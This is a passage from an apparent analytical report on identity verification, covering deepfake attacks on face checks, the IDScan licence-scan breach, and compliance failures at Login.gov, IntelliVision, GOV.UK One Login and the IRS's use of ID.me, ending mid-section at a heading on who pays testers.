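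The Commission answered that it also relies on parents, and that the aim is to prevent children's "unintended exposure" to unsuitable content. Officials had already admitted in April that a VPN or an older sibling could get a child past the app. The app could still be useful for that modest aim despite Moore's attacks, but a bank verifying a customer's identity would need something much stronger.

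### Have criminals done this too?

Two reported criminal cases in China, listed in slides from a Black Hat talk (2023), suggest that criminals were defeating face checks before most of these studies appeared. In 2019, two men got past a local bank's face recognition system and created 76 fake accounts. In 2020, prosecutors brought a case against criminals who had been exploiting face recognition on a government website since 2018 to create fake tax invoices.

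Li and colleagues describe what is probably the same tax fraud. They write that the scammers used freely available deepfake software and that the invoices were worth $76.2 million. The government presumably lost less, because that figure is the value of the invoices, not the unpaid tax.

Both accounts are brief summaries by security researchers and don't include what testing the bank or the tax website had done. Court records would be better evidence. If the fraud began in 2018, that was about six years before CEN published the first standard for testing injection attack detection, so a careful official could have hired a penetration tester but couldn't have requested a standard laboratory test.

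In another fraud, an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The deepfake fooled a person rather than a biometric check, so the case doesn't belong here, though people often cite it alongside these.

### Why did earlier checks miss these weaknesses?

In this table, "documented" means the sources establish both the weakness and the reason for it. "Inferred" means the reason fits the facts but nobody has confirmed it.

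| Weakness | Likely reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| German vendor accepted injected deepfakes | Outside the test's scope | Documented |
| Chinese cloud services accepted injected deepfakes | Outside the test's scope, or no assessment | Inferred |
| Five age-estimation systems accepted a screen | No assessment, or a different version or setting from the one tested | Inferred |
| Mobile face libraries had design faults | Outside the scope of camera tests | Inferred |
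| Sixteen websites sent the video before the age check | Flaw in the customer's integration | Documented |
| Windows Hello for Business accepted altered templates | Optional protection off or unavailable | Documented |
| EU app's PIN and biometric protections failed in April | No independent assessment before the announcement | Inferred |
| EU app's proof of age worked for someone else in July | Limit of the design | Inferred |
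| Chinese tax website accepted deepfakes | Attack newer than any standard test | Inferred |

Most of the reasons are inferences because the studies rarely record which certificates a product held. The German vendor is the only one here with a known test result from the time of the attack. Where studies use code names for companies, readers can't look up the certificates themselves.

None of these cases shows that a vendor passed a test and then weakened its product with an update. This may well happen, but it would be hard for an outside researcher to prove, because they would have to attack both the certified version and the later one, and a cloud service usually offers customers only its current version.

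The forwarding attack on the EU app doesn't fit any of the usual reasons. A code reviewer could confirm that every line worked as intended and still miss the problem. To find it, someone would have had to ask whether a proof that hides its owner's identity can also stop the owner from lending it out.

### How common are failures like these?

Published cases don't show how often deployed products fail, because researchers mostly publish attacks that work. Suppose different teams tested 40 products and defeated ten. If only the successful teams published, the published failure rate would be 100%, even though only 25% of the tested products had failed.

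Two of the studies partly avoid this problem. Li and colleagues selected their six main vendors for their position in the Chinese market. Lavermicocca and colleagues tested all ten face-based providers they found on 154 popular adult websites, rather than choosing easy targets. They found a weakness in all ten, which is a fair description of that market at the time, though banks may buy better products.

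Even so, accepting one fake is a low bar for failure. With 18 combinations and three tries at each, a system faced up to 54 attempts. If it stopped 95% of attempts and each was independent, its chance of accepting at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁴ = 0.94

If ten systems were that good, there would be about a 50% chance that all of them would fail, so "every provider failed" could be true of ten fairly good products. But bad luck can't plausibly explain the three systems that accepted all 18 combinations or the fourth that accepted 14.

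The studies could also understate the danger. Academic researchers have limited time and can't lawfully buy stolen licences, and Lavermicocca and colleagues chose not to make high-quality forgeries. A criminal group could use stolen licences and high-quality forgeries, and could spend months on one bank if the accounts were valuable enough.

Vendors have reasons to emphasise evidence that their products resist attack. FaceTec's *Liveness Security Report Q2 2022* (2023) describes a $600,000 bounty programme for people who can fool its liveness detector. FaceTec says blocking these attacks proves that its software can stop all known attacks of five types. An open offer of that size is a much better challenge than a test with a fixed list of fakes, but it can't prove that no attack works, because a criminal with a reliable method might earn more by using it. Measuring how often identity checks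 fail in practice would require counting successful frauds among all the checks a bank runs, and the bank doesn't know about the impostors it never caught.

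## How well is the data held by identity companies protected?

Some of the impostors a bank never catches may be using copies of documents kept from an earlier identity check. When a customer shows a licence to rent a car, the company that checks it may keep a picture of it for years. Even a perfect liveness detector can't protect that picture, because a thief can break into the company's storage without going through a camera check.

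A stolen ID scan helps fraudsters because its details match the outside records that a bank checks, and its photograph is enough to start a deepfake. Weak storage at one company therefore makes identity checks at other companies easier to beat.

### The sale of 170 million scans

Krebs (2026), an independent security journalist, reported on 1 September that a dark-web service called Nexus had begun selling scans of identity documents. Its operators claimed to have scans for more than 170 million people in North America, including scans of over 153 million driving licences. They offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample.

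More than a dozen friends and relatives let Krebs search for their licences, and he found nine. All nine people had been travelling on or near the date stamped on their scan. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk at the same time, and their scans were seconds apart. The security researcher Zach Edwards hadn't rented a car, but a cannabis dispensary in Las Vegas had scanned his licence. IDScan.net, an identity company in Louisiana, listed Hertz as a customer and had announced an exclusive deal with the dispensary's owner.

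That evidence was circumstantial, but IDScan confirmed a breach three days later. In its latest account, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the company says an intruder had access to part of its cloud from 4 April to 2 September. It also says that the breach affected only VeriScan, the platform its customers use to scan visitors' documents, and that it knows of no misuse. The FBI is investigating.

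There is very good evidence that somebody was selling real scans, and IDScan admits the intrusion. The alleged size and duration of the theft are still unproven, as is the claim that every scan on Nexus came from IDScan.

IDScan's estimate of the breach's size is far lower than the sellers'. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company told the Illinois attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected. A blank search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records, so the sellers probably didn't invent their total. One person can have many records, but for IDScan's and the sellers' figures both to be right, the average person would need 10 to 12 licence records. A regular dispensary customer could easily have that many, but someone who rents a car once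 a year wouldn't.

Krebs's search also found more people than the lower figure would lead us to expect. Fifteen million people would be about one US driver in 16, so even a search for 20 people would normally find one or two, but Krebs found nine. His friends and relatives aren't a random sample, and some of them travelled together, but 15 million still looks low. IDScan called the estimate preliminary and didn't explain its method.

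The sellers also said they had been copying new data for over a year. Krebs saw the number of licences on Nexus grow by nearly 400,000 in a day. At that pace, collecting 153 million would take about 380 days. IDScan performs about 21 million checks a month, or 105 million in five months. If the sellers' total is right, the intruder either got in before April or also took older scans that IDScan had kept. Krebs's own scan dated from June 2025, which fits both explanations.

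IDScan has disclosed little about what the intruder took. Its notice says that names, contact details, dates of birth and document numbers may have been involved, but it doesn't mention the images that Nexus was selling. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the company also told search engines not to list the notice. By 7 September, IDScan faced four proposed class actions, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*.

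Some of the scans showed the licence under infrared and ultraviolet light, which document readers use to spot forgeries. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reported in December that experts had warned a forger could use these images as a template. The images would help most against scanners at a counter. A phone can't properly examine ultraviolet features, so the ordinary picture would be more useful to an impostor trying to fool Ruth's bank.

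### What IDScan's certificates covered

IDScan had passed both of the management audits that vendors mention most. *Hooray*, a post on its website, announced a SOC 2 Type 2 report in October 2022. The company's press release *IDScan.net achieves ISO 27001 certification, strengthening commitment to data security and privacy* lists the VeriScan platform within the certificate's scope. The intruder got into VeriScan, so a narrow scope, the usual explanation when a certified company has a breach, doesn't seem to apply here.

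The press release gives no date, so the certificate may have expired before the breach. The 2022 SOC 2 report covers a period before the breach, though IDScan may have had newer reports that only customers could see. No public record shows whether an auditor had warned the company about the weakness.

The auditors in both cases might not have objected to how much data IDScan stored. According to IDScan, the privacy part of SOC 2 compares how a company keeps and deletes personal data with its privacy notice and a set of general principles. A company that openly keeps scans for a long time could still pass. IDScan also wrote only that it strives to meet all five parts of SOC 2, so its auditors may not have examined all five.

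IDScan disclosed in its documentation that it kept every record in its cloud by default for new customers, and that customers on the cheapest plan had to upgrade to limit how long it kept the scanned images. Caesars Entertainment, which IDScan still listed as a customer, told Krebs that it had stopped using VeriScan in February 2025 and hadn't authorised IDScan to keep data from its accounts.

Other vendors may be no better. The Industry Group, which tracks companies that sell document scanners, reviewed 26 vendors in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images. Its analyst Craig Keefner said companies across the industry archive scans they needed only for a yes-or-no decision, a practice he called "an architectural default."

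### A vendor copies passports at airport checkpoints

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses machines that check passengers' documents and compare their faces with the document photos. In September 2026, the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published an audit of the technology. According to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026), the main finding was that a vendor could access and extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge.

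Bureaucracy Times, a blog openly hostile to TSA, gives more detail in *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026). It reports that the vendor extracted passengers' data while fixing faults and improving the software. TSA had no policy for this, no log of when data left the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted its copies. Nobody told the passengers. TSA accepted all three recommendations about vendor access, but one was still unresolved when the audit came out.

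The auditors found that TSA's routine deletion worked, but it did not remove the copies the vendor had taken. A passenger could truthfully be told that the checkpoint had deleted her passport image while the vendor still had a copy.

None of these accounts reports that the vendor misused the images or that a thief obtained them. They also don't name the vendor, but Defense Daily's *TSA Selects IDEMIA For Biometric-Enabled Credential Authentication System* reported that IDEMIA won the contract for the machines. IDEMIA's liveness detector did well against masks in the government rally, but TSA couldn't have learned from such results who was copying the images afterwards.

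In *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, Cope and Ladun (2026) report that the inspector general called the privacy problem a "significant weakness". Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* that a separate audit found vulnerabilities that could give an attacker access to TSA's networks and sensitive information.

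TSA had received related warnings. Staff at a federal privacy board reported in May 2025 that the department's privacy chief had never done a required compliance review of the programme. According to the privacy group EPIC, they also recommended regular independent audits that the public could read.

### Earlier leaks

US Customs and Border Protection, another agency in the same department, had already lost face images through a contractor. Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020) reported that the agency failed to protect 184,000 images of travellers before a breach in 2019. A subcontractor called Perceptics had copied the images to its own network without the agency's permission, and hackers then broke into that network. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Blames CBP For Failing To Protect Biometric Data* reported that some of the images reached the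 dark web and that the inspector general blamed the lack of an encrypted device. The department therefore knew by 2020 that a contractor could take images unnoticed and expose them to theft.

Discord, a chat service, announced in October 2025 that an attacker had targeted a customer-support supplier and might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Discord named the supplier as 5CA, but 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems or that it handled identity documents for Discord. Outsiders can't tell whose controls failed. An audit of an automated age check could easily miss a support desk that also receives identity documents.

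In June 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that the login details of an employee at AU10TIX, an Israeli identity company, had been online for more than a year. The login details gave access to a logging system, which engineers use to trace faults, and the system contained links to images of people's documents. AU10TIX said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. Its *Trust Center* now lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard, but that doesn't show which of them the company held when the login details leaked.

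| Case | Security certificates | Where the weakness lay | Known audit warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDScan, 2026 | ISO/IEC 27001, covering the breached platform, and SOC 2; current status unclear | IDScan's own cloud | None public |
| TSA checkpoints, 2026 | Not established | Vendor's access, which TSA didn't monitor | Related warnings in 2020 and 2025 |
| US border agency, 2019 | Not established | Subcontractor | None public |
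| Discord, 2025 | Not established | Support supplier, which denies it | None public |
| AU10TIX, 2024 | Not established for the time of the leak | Employee's login to a logging system | None public |

The table may make direct suppliers look safer than they are. IDScan's weakness was in its own cloud, but to a Hertz customer, IDScan was the supplier in the background. Keefner points out that consumers can't find out which vendor processed their scan, and that a franchisee using a machine chosen by head office often can't either.

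### Stricter audits or less data?

On 23 November 2026 six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity companies about the breach. They asked the companies to look for weaknesses more actively and to collect, keep and share less personal data, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*. A simple calculation shows how much each change could help. If a company scans documents at a steady rate and an intruder copies everything, then:

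Scans stolen = scans per month × (months the company keeps them + months the intruder goes unnoticed)

These are the results for an invented company that scans 1 million documents a month.

| How long the company keeps scans | Intruder unnoticed for 5 months | Intruder unnoticed for 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 41 million | 36.2 million |
| 1 month | 6 million | 1.2 million |
| 1 day | 5 million | 0.3 million |

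Catching an intruder quickly hardly helps a company with a three-year archive, because most of the scans are there on the first day. Deleting scans sooner helps much more, but an intruder who stays for five months still gets the 5 million scans that arrive in that time. Keefner said that a machine that keeps nothing "cannot become the source of a 153-million-record listing". That is slightly overstated, because a patient intruder who controlled the system could copy scans as they passed through, but that would be much harder than copying an archive.

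#### What stricter audits would cost

The main advantage of better audits is that companies could keep every record that investigators or the law might need. Audits can also improve those records. With good logs, a company could work out whose scans an intruder had copied. IDScan hasn't said whether it has such logs.

An expert writing for SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, advised customers to require logging, retention limits, access to evidence and regular independent checks in their contracts. Another expert reported that his penetration-testing team had broken into stores of scanned licences and passports several times. Testing these stores can therefore find weaknesses before criminals do, if the vendor agrees to it.

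But the intruder at IDScan could have arrived and left between two yearly audits. Audits can also be slow. The DHS inspector general's office announced its TSA audit on 21 January 2025 (DHS OIG, 2025) and published the results almost 20 months later. Small vendors would struggle to pay for frequent testing, and every auditor who examines real records is one more person with access to them.

#### What keeping less would cost

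Deleting scans can make fraud harder to investigate. Suppose an impostor opens an account in Ruth's name and she discovers it a year later. The stored selfie might be her best proof that she didn't open it, and it might help the police find the person who did. Old images also let a company notice when the same person applies under several names. IDScan used stored scans to check later ones, according to Whittaker, so its customers would lose that check if the scans were deleted.

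Vendors may also want the images to train their software. One of the SANS commentators noted that IDScan advertised models "trained on hundreds of millions" of documents and asked where those documents had come from. The question is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that IDScan used its customers' scans.

Banks have less freedom than a dispensary to delete customers' identity data. British and EU money-laundering rules generally require them to keep copies of the documents they used to identify a customer until five years after the customer leaves. American banks must also keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, but they can record details of the document, such as its type, number and expiry date, instead of keeping a picture of it.

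Even when a bank has to keep a copy, its vendor usually doesn't have to. The bank could store Ruth's file itself and require the vendor to delete its copy once the check is over. Someone who broke into the vendor then wouldn't get the customer files of every bank it served, though a break-in at the bank would still expose that bank's files. The bank could also move old files to storage that its everyday systems can't reach, which would greatly slow down intruders with only a small delay for investigators.

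For car rental desks and dispensaries, the case for keeping images is weaker, but American law often doesn't make them delete anything. Krebs's December article gives examples from Keefner:

- Illinois requires dispensaries to scan every customer's ID and sets no limit on how long they can keep the image.
- Texas and Washington limit how long companies can keep biometric data such as face geometry, but the limits don't cover a photograph of a licence.
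- Arizona forbids adult websites from keeping the evidence of an age check, but the ban doesn't apply to shops.

Compliance with deletion rules would also need to be audited, as the TSA case shows. An auditor who checked only the agency's own machines would have found that they deleted images properly. The auditor also had to check what the vendor had copied. An identity company's customers would likewise need to know what its support desk, logging system and subcontractors had copied.

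Ruth's bank could start by checking the price list. The Industry Group found that vendors often offer the option of keeping no images only on their more expensive plans, so customers who choose a cheaper plan end up with more stored images. It expects vendors to reverse this by advertising that they keep nothing and charging extra for storage.

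## What happens when a claim of compliance is false, lapsed or unchecked?

A bank that pays its vendor extra to keep no images still has to trust the vendor to delete them, just as it trusts the vendor's certificates and advertised assurance levels. In the United States and Britain, some such claims have been false or out of date, and some customers never measured whether the product worked. Most of these cases involved services far bigger than any that Ruth's bank runs.

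### Login.gov and the missing selfie

Login.gov gives Americans one account for many federal services. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched it in 2017 and charges other agencies to use it. Some of those agencies needed IAL2, for which NIST's guidelines require the provider to have face-matching software or a trained person compare the applicant with the photo on their identity document.

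In 2019, GSA's chief information officer wrote that Login.gov "can support user validation at identity assurance level 1 or 2", according to *Identity Verification* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, a report by GSA's inspector general, concluded that Login.gov had never made the required comparison for any customer agency. Login.gov examined pictures of the licence and checked the details against outside records. Those checks are useful, but an impostor with Ruth's licence and Social Security number who could also receive the confirmation code would not have needed to look like her.

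Anyone who enrolled in Login.gov could have noticed that it never asked for a selfie. According to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concluded in January 2020 that Login.gov didn't offer IAL2 and that the agency would need another supplier. Other agencies kept buying the service. Login.gov's managers learned in 2020 that IAL2 wasn't available, but they didn't notify customers until February 2022, and they kept charging for it after that. By May 2022 they had billed their IAL2 customers more than $10 million.

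That figure overstates the value of the missing comparison because it includes checks that Login.gov did carry out. The inspector general also found that GSA used misleading language to get more funding for the project. In 2021, a year after the managers learned of the problem, a federal technology fund awarded Login.gov about $187 million.

#### Was bias a good reason?

GSA suspended its work on meeting the standard while it was still misleading its customers. It explained publicly that it wouldn't use face matching for government benefits until it was confident that the technology treated vulnerable groups fairly. The worry was reasonable, because NIST had reported in 2019 that many face matchers mistook two different people for the same person more often if they were women, or of African or East Asian descent.

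But this was a reason to stop offering IAL2, and GSA kept selling it. GSA could also have met the standard without face-matching software, since a trained person may make the comparison. It later tried this at post offices, in a pilot that ended in March 2024.

#### From exposure to a government-wide mandate

GSA's lawyers told the inspector general about possible misconduct, and the investigation began in April 2022. The report came out in March 2023, more than three years after the IRS saw the problem. It blamed weak controls and a "hands-off culture" and made five recommendations, all of which GSA accepted. MeriTalk reported that Sonny Hashmi, the GSA commissioner responsible, called the misrepresentations "absolutely unacceptable" at a House hearing. An inspector general can't fine an agency, and a fine would only have moved public money within the government.

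No independent auditor had certified Login.gov by July 2024, and 12 large agencies told GAO that its failure to follow NIST's guidelines was a problem for them. In October 2024, 19 months after the inspector general's report, GSA announced that Login.gov had been certified at IAL2.

Since then Login.gov has become much more important. In September 2026 the White House made it compulsory across the federal government within two years, and within one year for websites behind the services it considers most important to the public (Kimery, 2026, *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout*). Social Security, which relies on Login.gov and the private company ID.me, now has 105 million online accounts (Kimery, 2026, *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*). Login.gov now also accepts mobile driver's licences, which people keep on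 their phones, and *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) describes further biometric and device checks against deepfakes.

The 2024 certificate can only have covered the older revision of NIST's guidelines, because the current one came out in 2025. An agency that has to join now should ask whether anyone has assessed Login.gov against the newer rules. Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* describes a GAO audit in which neither Login.gov nor ID.me fully met NIST's five categories of data protection, though another commercial service, Okta, did.

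### IntelliVision's unsupported claims

IntelliVision, a San Jose company, sells face recognition software for home security systems and smart-home panels. It advertised the software with the kind of promises that vendors of identity checks make, though its users aren't opening bank accounts. In December 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving customers.

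| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | False or misleading |
| No gender or racial bias | No evidence to support it |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants of their pictures |
| A photo or video can't trick it | Not enough evidence to support it |

The last allegation is that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its anti-spoofing claim (anti-spoofing is another name for PAD). The FTC didn't announce a test in which a photo had fooled the software, so nobody outside the case knows how well the anti-spoofing worked. But IntelliVision could hardly have proved the claim as worded, because even a perfect laboratory score doesn't show that no fake can work.

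The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC finalized its order in January 2025 by a 5-0 vote. The order bans IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across different groups or its ability to detect fakes. The company must have "competent and reliable testing" to support any claim about these things before making it.

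The FTC announced no fine, refunds or recall. Its account of the order doesn't mention an outside laboratory or a minimum score. IntelliVision can keep selling the same software, and if it stops making claims about anti-spoofing, the order doesn't require it to test that feature. Customers could therefore end up with less information about the product than before, though the earlier information may have been false.

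The lack of a fine is normal, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its main law. It can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order, which could cost IntelliVision up to $51,744 per violation. Other vendors are under no such order, so the main risks they face from a first case are publicity and legal bills.

A year earlier, the FTC had banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, but that case was about how a shop used the technology. The closest later case is probably the one against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised 98% accuracy when testing found 53% on general text. The FTC's order also required Workado to have evidence for future claims. Workado doesn't check identities, and there is no well-known later FTC case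 about a vendor's anti-spoofing claims.

### How iProov's lapse cost One Login its certificate

GOV.UK One Login obtained its certificate under the British government's own trust framework in December 2024 and lost it about four months later. iProov, which supplies the face check, had let its certificate lapse, and One Login's certificate depended on it. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk One Login loses certification for digital identity trust framework* made the loss public in May 2025.

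iProov explained that it regularly reviews its certifications "against customer requirements" and that, after a standard review, it had allowed this one to lapse. It said it would recertify in line with what customers needed. This suggests that GDS, one of its most prominent customers, either hadn't made the certificate a condition of its contract or hadn't enforced the condition. The contract isn't public, so that remains a guess. Ministers later called the lapse "a supply chain issue".

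In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament that the suspension did not result from any change in One Login's product, approach or security. Her answer, published on Parallel Parliament, is believable. The software presumably worked the same the day after the certificate lapsed as the day before, and iProov still held a FIDO certificate for face verification. In March 2025 One Login still had its government certificate while a red team was showing that intruders could go unnoticed inside the system. The certificate was therefore a poor guide to One Login's security, whether or not it was valid. When it lapsed, One Login lost an outsider's regular confirmation that it followed the rules.

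#### Business as usual

One Login stayed open after losing its certification. It had six million users and more than 50 services when Computer Weekly reported the loss. By mid-January 2026 it had 13 million users and 120 services, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK One Login regains DIATF certification by Kantara but role questions linger*. On 18 November 2025, mandatory identity checks began at Companies House, the official register of British companies, which had been using One Login since March. Lloyd said certification was "not a necessary condition" for this.

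Computer Weekly, by contrast, described certification as mandatory for identity systems linked to public services. It gave the example of companies that check people's right to work or rent a home, which must follow the framework. Such a company would probably have lost customers if its certificate had lapsed for six months. The government was more lenient with itself, although it could argue that shutting out six million people because of a supplier's paperwork would have done more harm.

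Kantara certified several of iProov's services on 16 October 2025. Six days later another minister, in a reply also on Parallel Parliament, said the government was still working with its supplier and its certifier to get One Login's certificate back. According to the official register's log, *Updates*, iProov joined on 9 January 2026 and One Login's department on 19 January. One Login therefore went without a certificate for at least six months and was off the register for about nine. Part of the later delay may have come from that winter's move to a new statutory register, which providers had to apply to join.

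#### Did GDS renew in time?

Biometric Update reported that One Login's new certificate would expire on 30 October 2026. GDS doesn't appear to have announced whether it renewed the certificate. A later edition of the log, *Updates*, lists no renewal up to 12 August, but that isn't a bad sign. The government told providers in *You should plan to renew your certification sooner than you think* (2025), a post on its digital identity blog, that they could renew up to 60 days early without losing any time, which for One Login meant from 31 August.

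The rules were changing at the same time. According to *UK digital verification services trust framework 1.0 pre-release*, all certificates against the old beta version expired on 31 March 2026, so One Login's must have been against the next version, 0.4. If GDS wanted to move to version 1.0, Kantara was the only certifier available in September, according to *Kantara first accredited to certify UK digital ID providers to framework v1.0* (Burt, 2026). Kantara had certified One Login before, so this may not have been much of an obstacle.

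The lapse doesn't seem to have hurt iProov either. Telecompaper's *iProov wins GBP 45 mln ID verification contract for One Login service* reports that GDS awarded the company a three-year contract worth up to £45 million, with an option for a fourth year. One Login had over 23 million users by then, so the award came after the lapse.

### A tax agency that didn't measure its supplier

The IRS rejected Login.gov and turned to ID.me, which Treasury officials said was then the only vendor certified at IAL2. It began using ID.me in June 2021 and had committed $234.7 million to the service by April 2025. Americans used the tax services behind ID.me's identity check more than 150 million times between 2021 and 2024. The IRS had noticed the missing selfie in Login.gov, and ID.me's certificate was genuine, but the agency did little of its own to find out how well ID.me worked.

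In a June 2025 audit, GAO found that the IRS couldn't show it had set measurable goals for identity proofing or evaluated the results. The IRS received many figures from ID.me but couldn't explain how it shared them internally or whether they reached the right staff. It also hadn't listed ID.me's face recognition in its inventory of AI systems, although its own policy required it to.

The IRS did check some of ID.me's work. It gave the company 12 privacy directives, including one to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours. IRS staff visited an ID.me office in Virginia and reviewed the code that deletes the data, and the code passed. The IRS also compared ID.me's usage figures with its own logs and met the company's staff every two weeks. But it had no view of its own on how often the system should wrongly accept impostors or reject honest taxpayers.

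#### Why the vendor's own figures weren't enough

One of ID.me's measures was the "true pass rate", which compares people who pass with people who fail a step and stop trying. It leaves out anyone who abandons the process and anyone ID.me considers very likely to be a fraudster. Suppose 1,000 people start. ID.me flags 100 as probable fraudsters, 200 give up, 140 fail and 560 pass:

True pass rate = 560 ÷ (560 + 140) = 80%

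Only 56% of those who started got through. Both figures in this invented example are correct, and the higher one may be fairer to ID.me if most of the 200 got bored. But the IRS might care about those 200, because some could be taxpayers who found the process too hard. Neither figure shows how many of the 560 are impostors.

That number matters more because, under the first order, the IRS paid only for people whose identities ID.me confirmed. V3Gate, which resells ID.me's service to the IRS, said this encourages good performance. The arrangement gives ID.me a reason to help honest people finish, but an impostor who passes also counts as a confirmed identity. ID.me sends the IRS an hourly report of fraudsters who got past its checks, which is useful as long as ID.me spots them afterwards.

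GAO didn't find that ID.me was performing badly. In 2022 the head of the IRS told the Senate that about 70% of people got through ID.me's check, compared with about 40% under the old system. That's a big improvement for taxpayers, but these rates don't measure fraud.

#### The contract didn't ask for it

The IRS answered that it had bought ID.me through a standing Treasury software agreement, which didn't require a plan for assessing performance. A contract for services usually would have required one. The agreement let the IRS move quickly when Congress ordered a new tax-credit website during the pandemic.

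The IRS did have such a plan for a much smaller purchase. Between August 2020 and August 2024, it committed $8.2 million to extra fraud analysis from ID.me under a different contract, which set performance standards and acceptable quality levels. The main service had no such standards or levels, although it cost nearly 29 times as much.

The IRS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO's latest notes, from May and June 2026, give their status.

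| Recommendation | Status in mid-2026 | IRS's target |
|---|---|---|
| Set measurable goals | Open; draft written | July 2026 |
| Evaluate results regularly | Open | October 2026 |
| Share vendors' performance data with the right staff | Open | October 2026 |
| Put ID.me's AI in the inventory and through the oversight process | Closed as implemented | Done |

Both target dates have passed, but GAO hasn't recorded the first three as complete. The IRS updated the inventory in September 2025, three months after the audit. That was the easiest job on the list, since it meant adding two entries and starting a review. It was also the only one backed by a specific IRS rule.

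### Who noticed, and what did it cost them?

| Case | Who found the problem | How long it lasted | Cost to the responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login.gov | The IRS in 2020, then GSA's lawyers and inspector general | Over two years of misleading claims; no IAL2 certificate until October 2024 | Public criticism and five recommendations |
| IntelliVision | The FTC | Not public | No fine announced; limits on future claims |
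| One Login and iProov | The scheme removed One Login automatically; a magazine told the public | At least six months uncertified, about nine off the register | No known penalty |
| IRS and ID.me | GAO | Four years before the audit; partly unresolved a year later | Four recommendations |

The response was quickest in the One Login case because the British scheme didn't need anyone to investigate. When a certificate expired, the services that depended on it came off the register. Automatic removal works well for expired certificates, but it wouldn't have caught Login.gov, which didn't need a certificate to tell its customers that it met IAL2.

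A certifier would very likely have caught the false claim, because the photo comparison is a basic requirement and easy to check for. Even a customer could have found it by going through enrolment. The IRS reached the right conclusion in January 2020, yet other agencies kept paying for more than two years. They may not have known what the IRS knew, or may have assumed that a government agency wouldn't misstate its own compliance.

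All four failures are public because an official or a reporter looked into them. If a small vendor exaggerates its liveness results to private banks, no inspector general oversees it and a magazine is unlikely to investigate. Nobody can estimate from these cases how common false claims are, but undiscovered ones have probably lasted longer.

### A missing rule or a rule without consequences?

In some cases higher penalties would not have helped, because there was no rule to enforce. The table separates steps that nobody was required to take from steps that someone was required to take but could neglect with little consequence.

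| Case | What no rule required | What a rule required, with little consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Login.gov | Independent proof of IAL2 before charging for it | Following NIST's guidelines, under a White House memorandum |
| IntelliVision | Testing the anti-spoofing before selling it | Having evidence for advertised claims |
| One Login | A certificate for use by Companies House, according to the government | A valid certificate to stay on the register |
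| IRS and ID.me | A performance plan in the main contract | Setting clear objectives, under federal standards for internal control |

A higher fine does nothing when the rule is missing. If IntelliVision had advertised its software without mentioning fakes, no penalty would have made it test the software. Someone would have to require the test, and small vendors would then have to pay for it. People disagree about whether the One Login case involved a missing rule or an unenforced one. If Computer Weekly is right that the certificate was mandatory, the government broke its own rule without consequence. If the minister is right, the framework never bound One Login in the way many private suppliers assumed.

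Where a rule does exist, a fine has to be large enough to outweigh both the profit from breaking it and the chance of never being caught:

Expected fine = chance of being caught × size of the fine

Suppose a vendor earns an extra €1 million from a false claim. With no fine for a first offence, the expected fine is zero however good the investigators are. A fine of €5 million, the lowest maximum that eIDAS lets countries set for companies, would outweigh the profit only if the vendor had more than a 20% chance of being caught. This calculation leaves out harm to the vendor's reputation, which could matter more to a vendor that sells only identity checks and is the only harm that IntelliVision clearly suffered.

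Australia can seek penalties from a company that falsely claims to be accredited. That rule might not have covered Login.gov's claim, which was that it met a technical standard.

Large public services are hard to punish even when the rules are clear. *Join the digital verification services register* (2024) explains that the British government can use powers in the 2025 Act to remove a provider from the register, but One Login has already operated without being on it. Switching One Login off would have hurt its users much more than GDS. The IRS had no second IAL2 supplier to use if ID.me had failed, and US agencies will soon have to use Login.gov whether or not they trust it. In all of these cases, officials could hardly use the most severe penalty, and they had few options between that and a recommendation.

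Ruth's bank is in a better position if it has a second supplier or can threaten to find one. It can write a contract that requires the vendor to report a lapsed certificate within a few days and sets smaller penalties, such as a reduced fee until the vendor renews it. iProov said it reviews its certifications against its customers' requirements, so a customer that wants a certificate maintained should require that in writing.

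## Would other ways of paying for, publishing and repeating tests find more?

Even if Ruth's bank has a contract that keeps every certificate current, the vendor usually still chooses the laboratory, pays it and decides whether to publish the result. Researchers have proposed changing each of these arrangements, testing more often or giving outsiders more access. No experiment seems to have tested any of these proposals on identity products, and the best evidence comes from Indian factories.

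### Who pays the tester?

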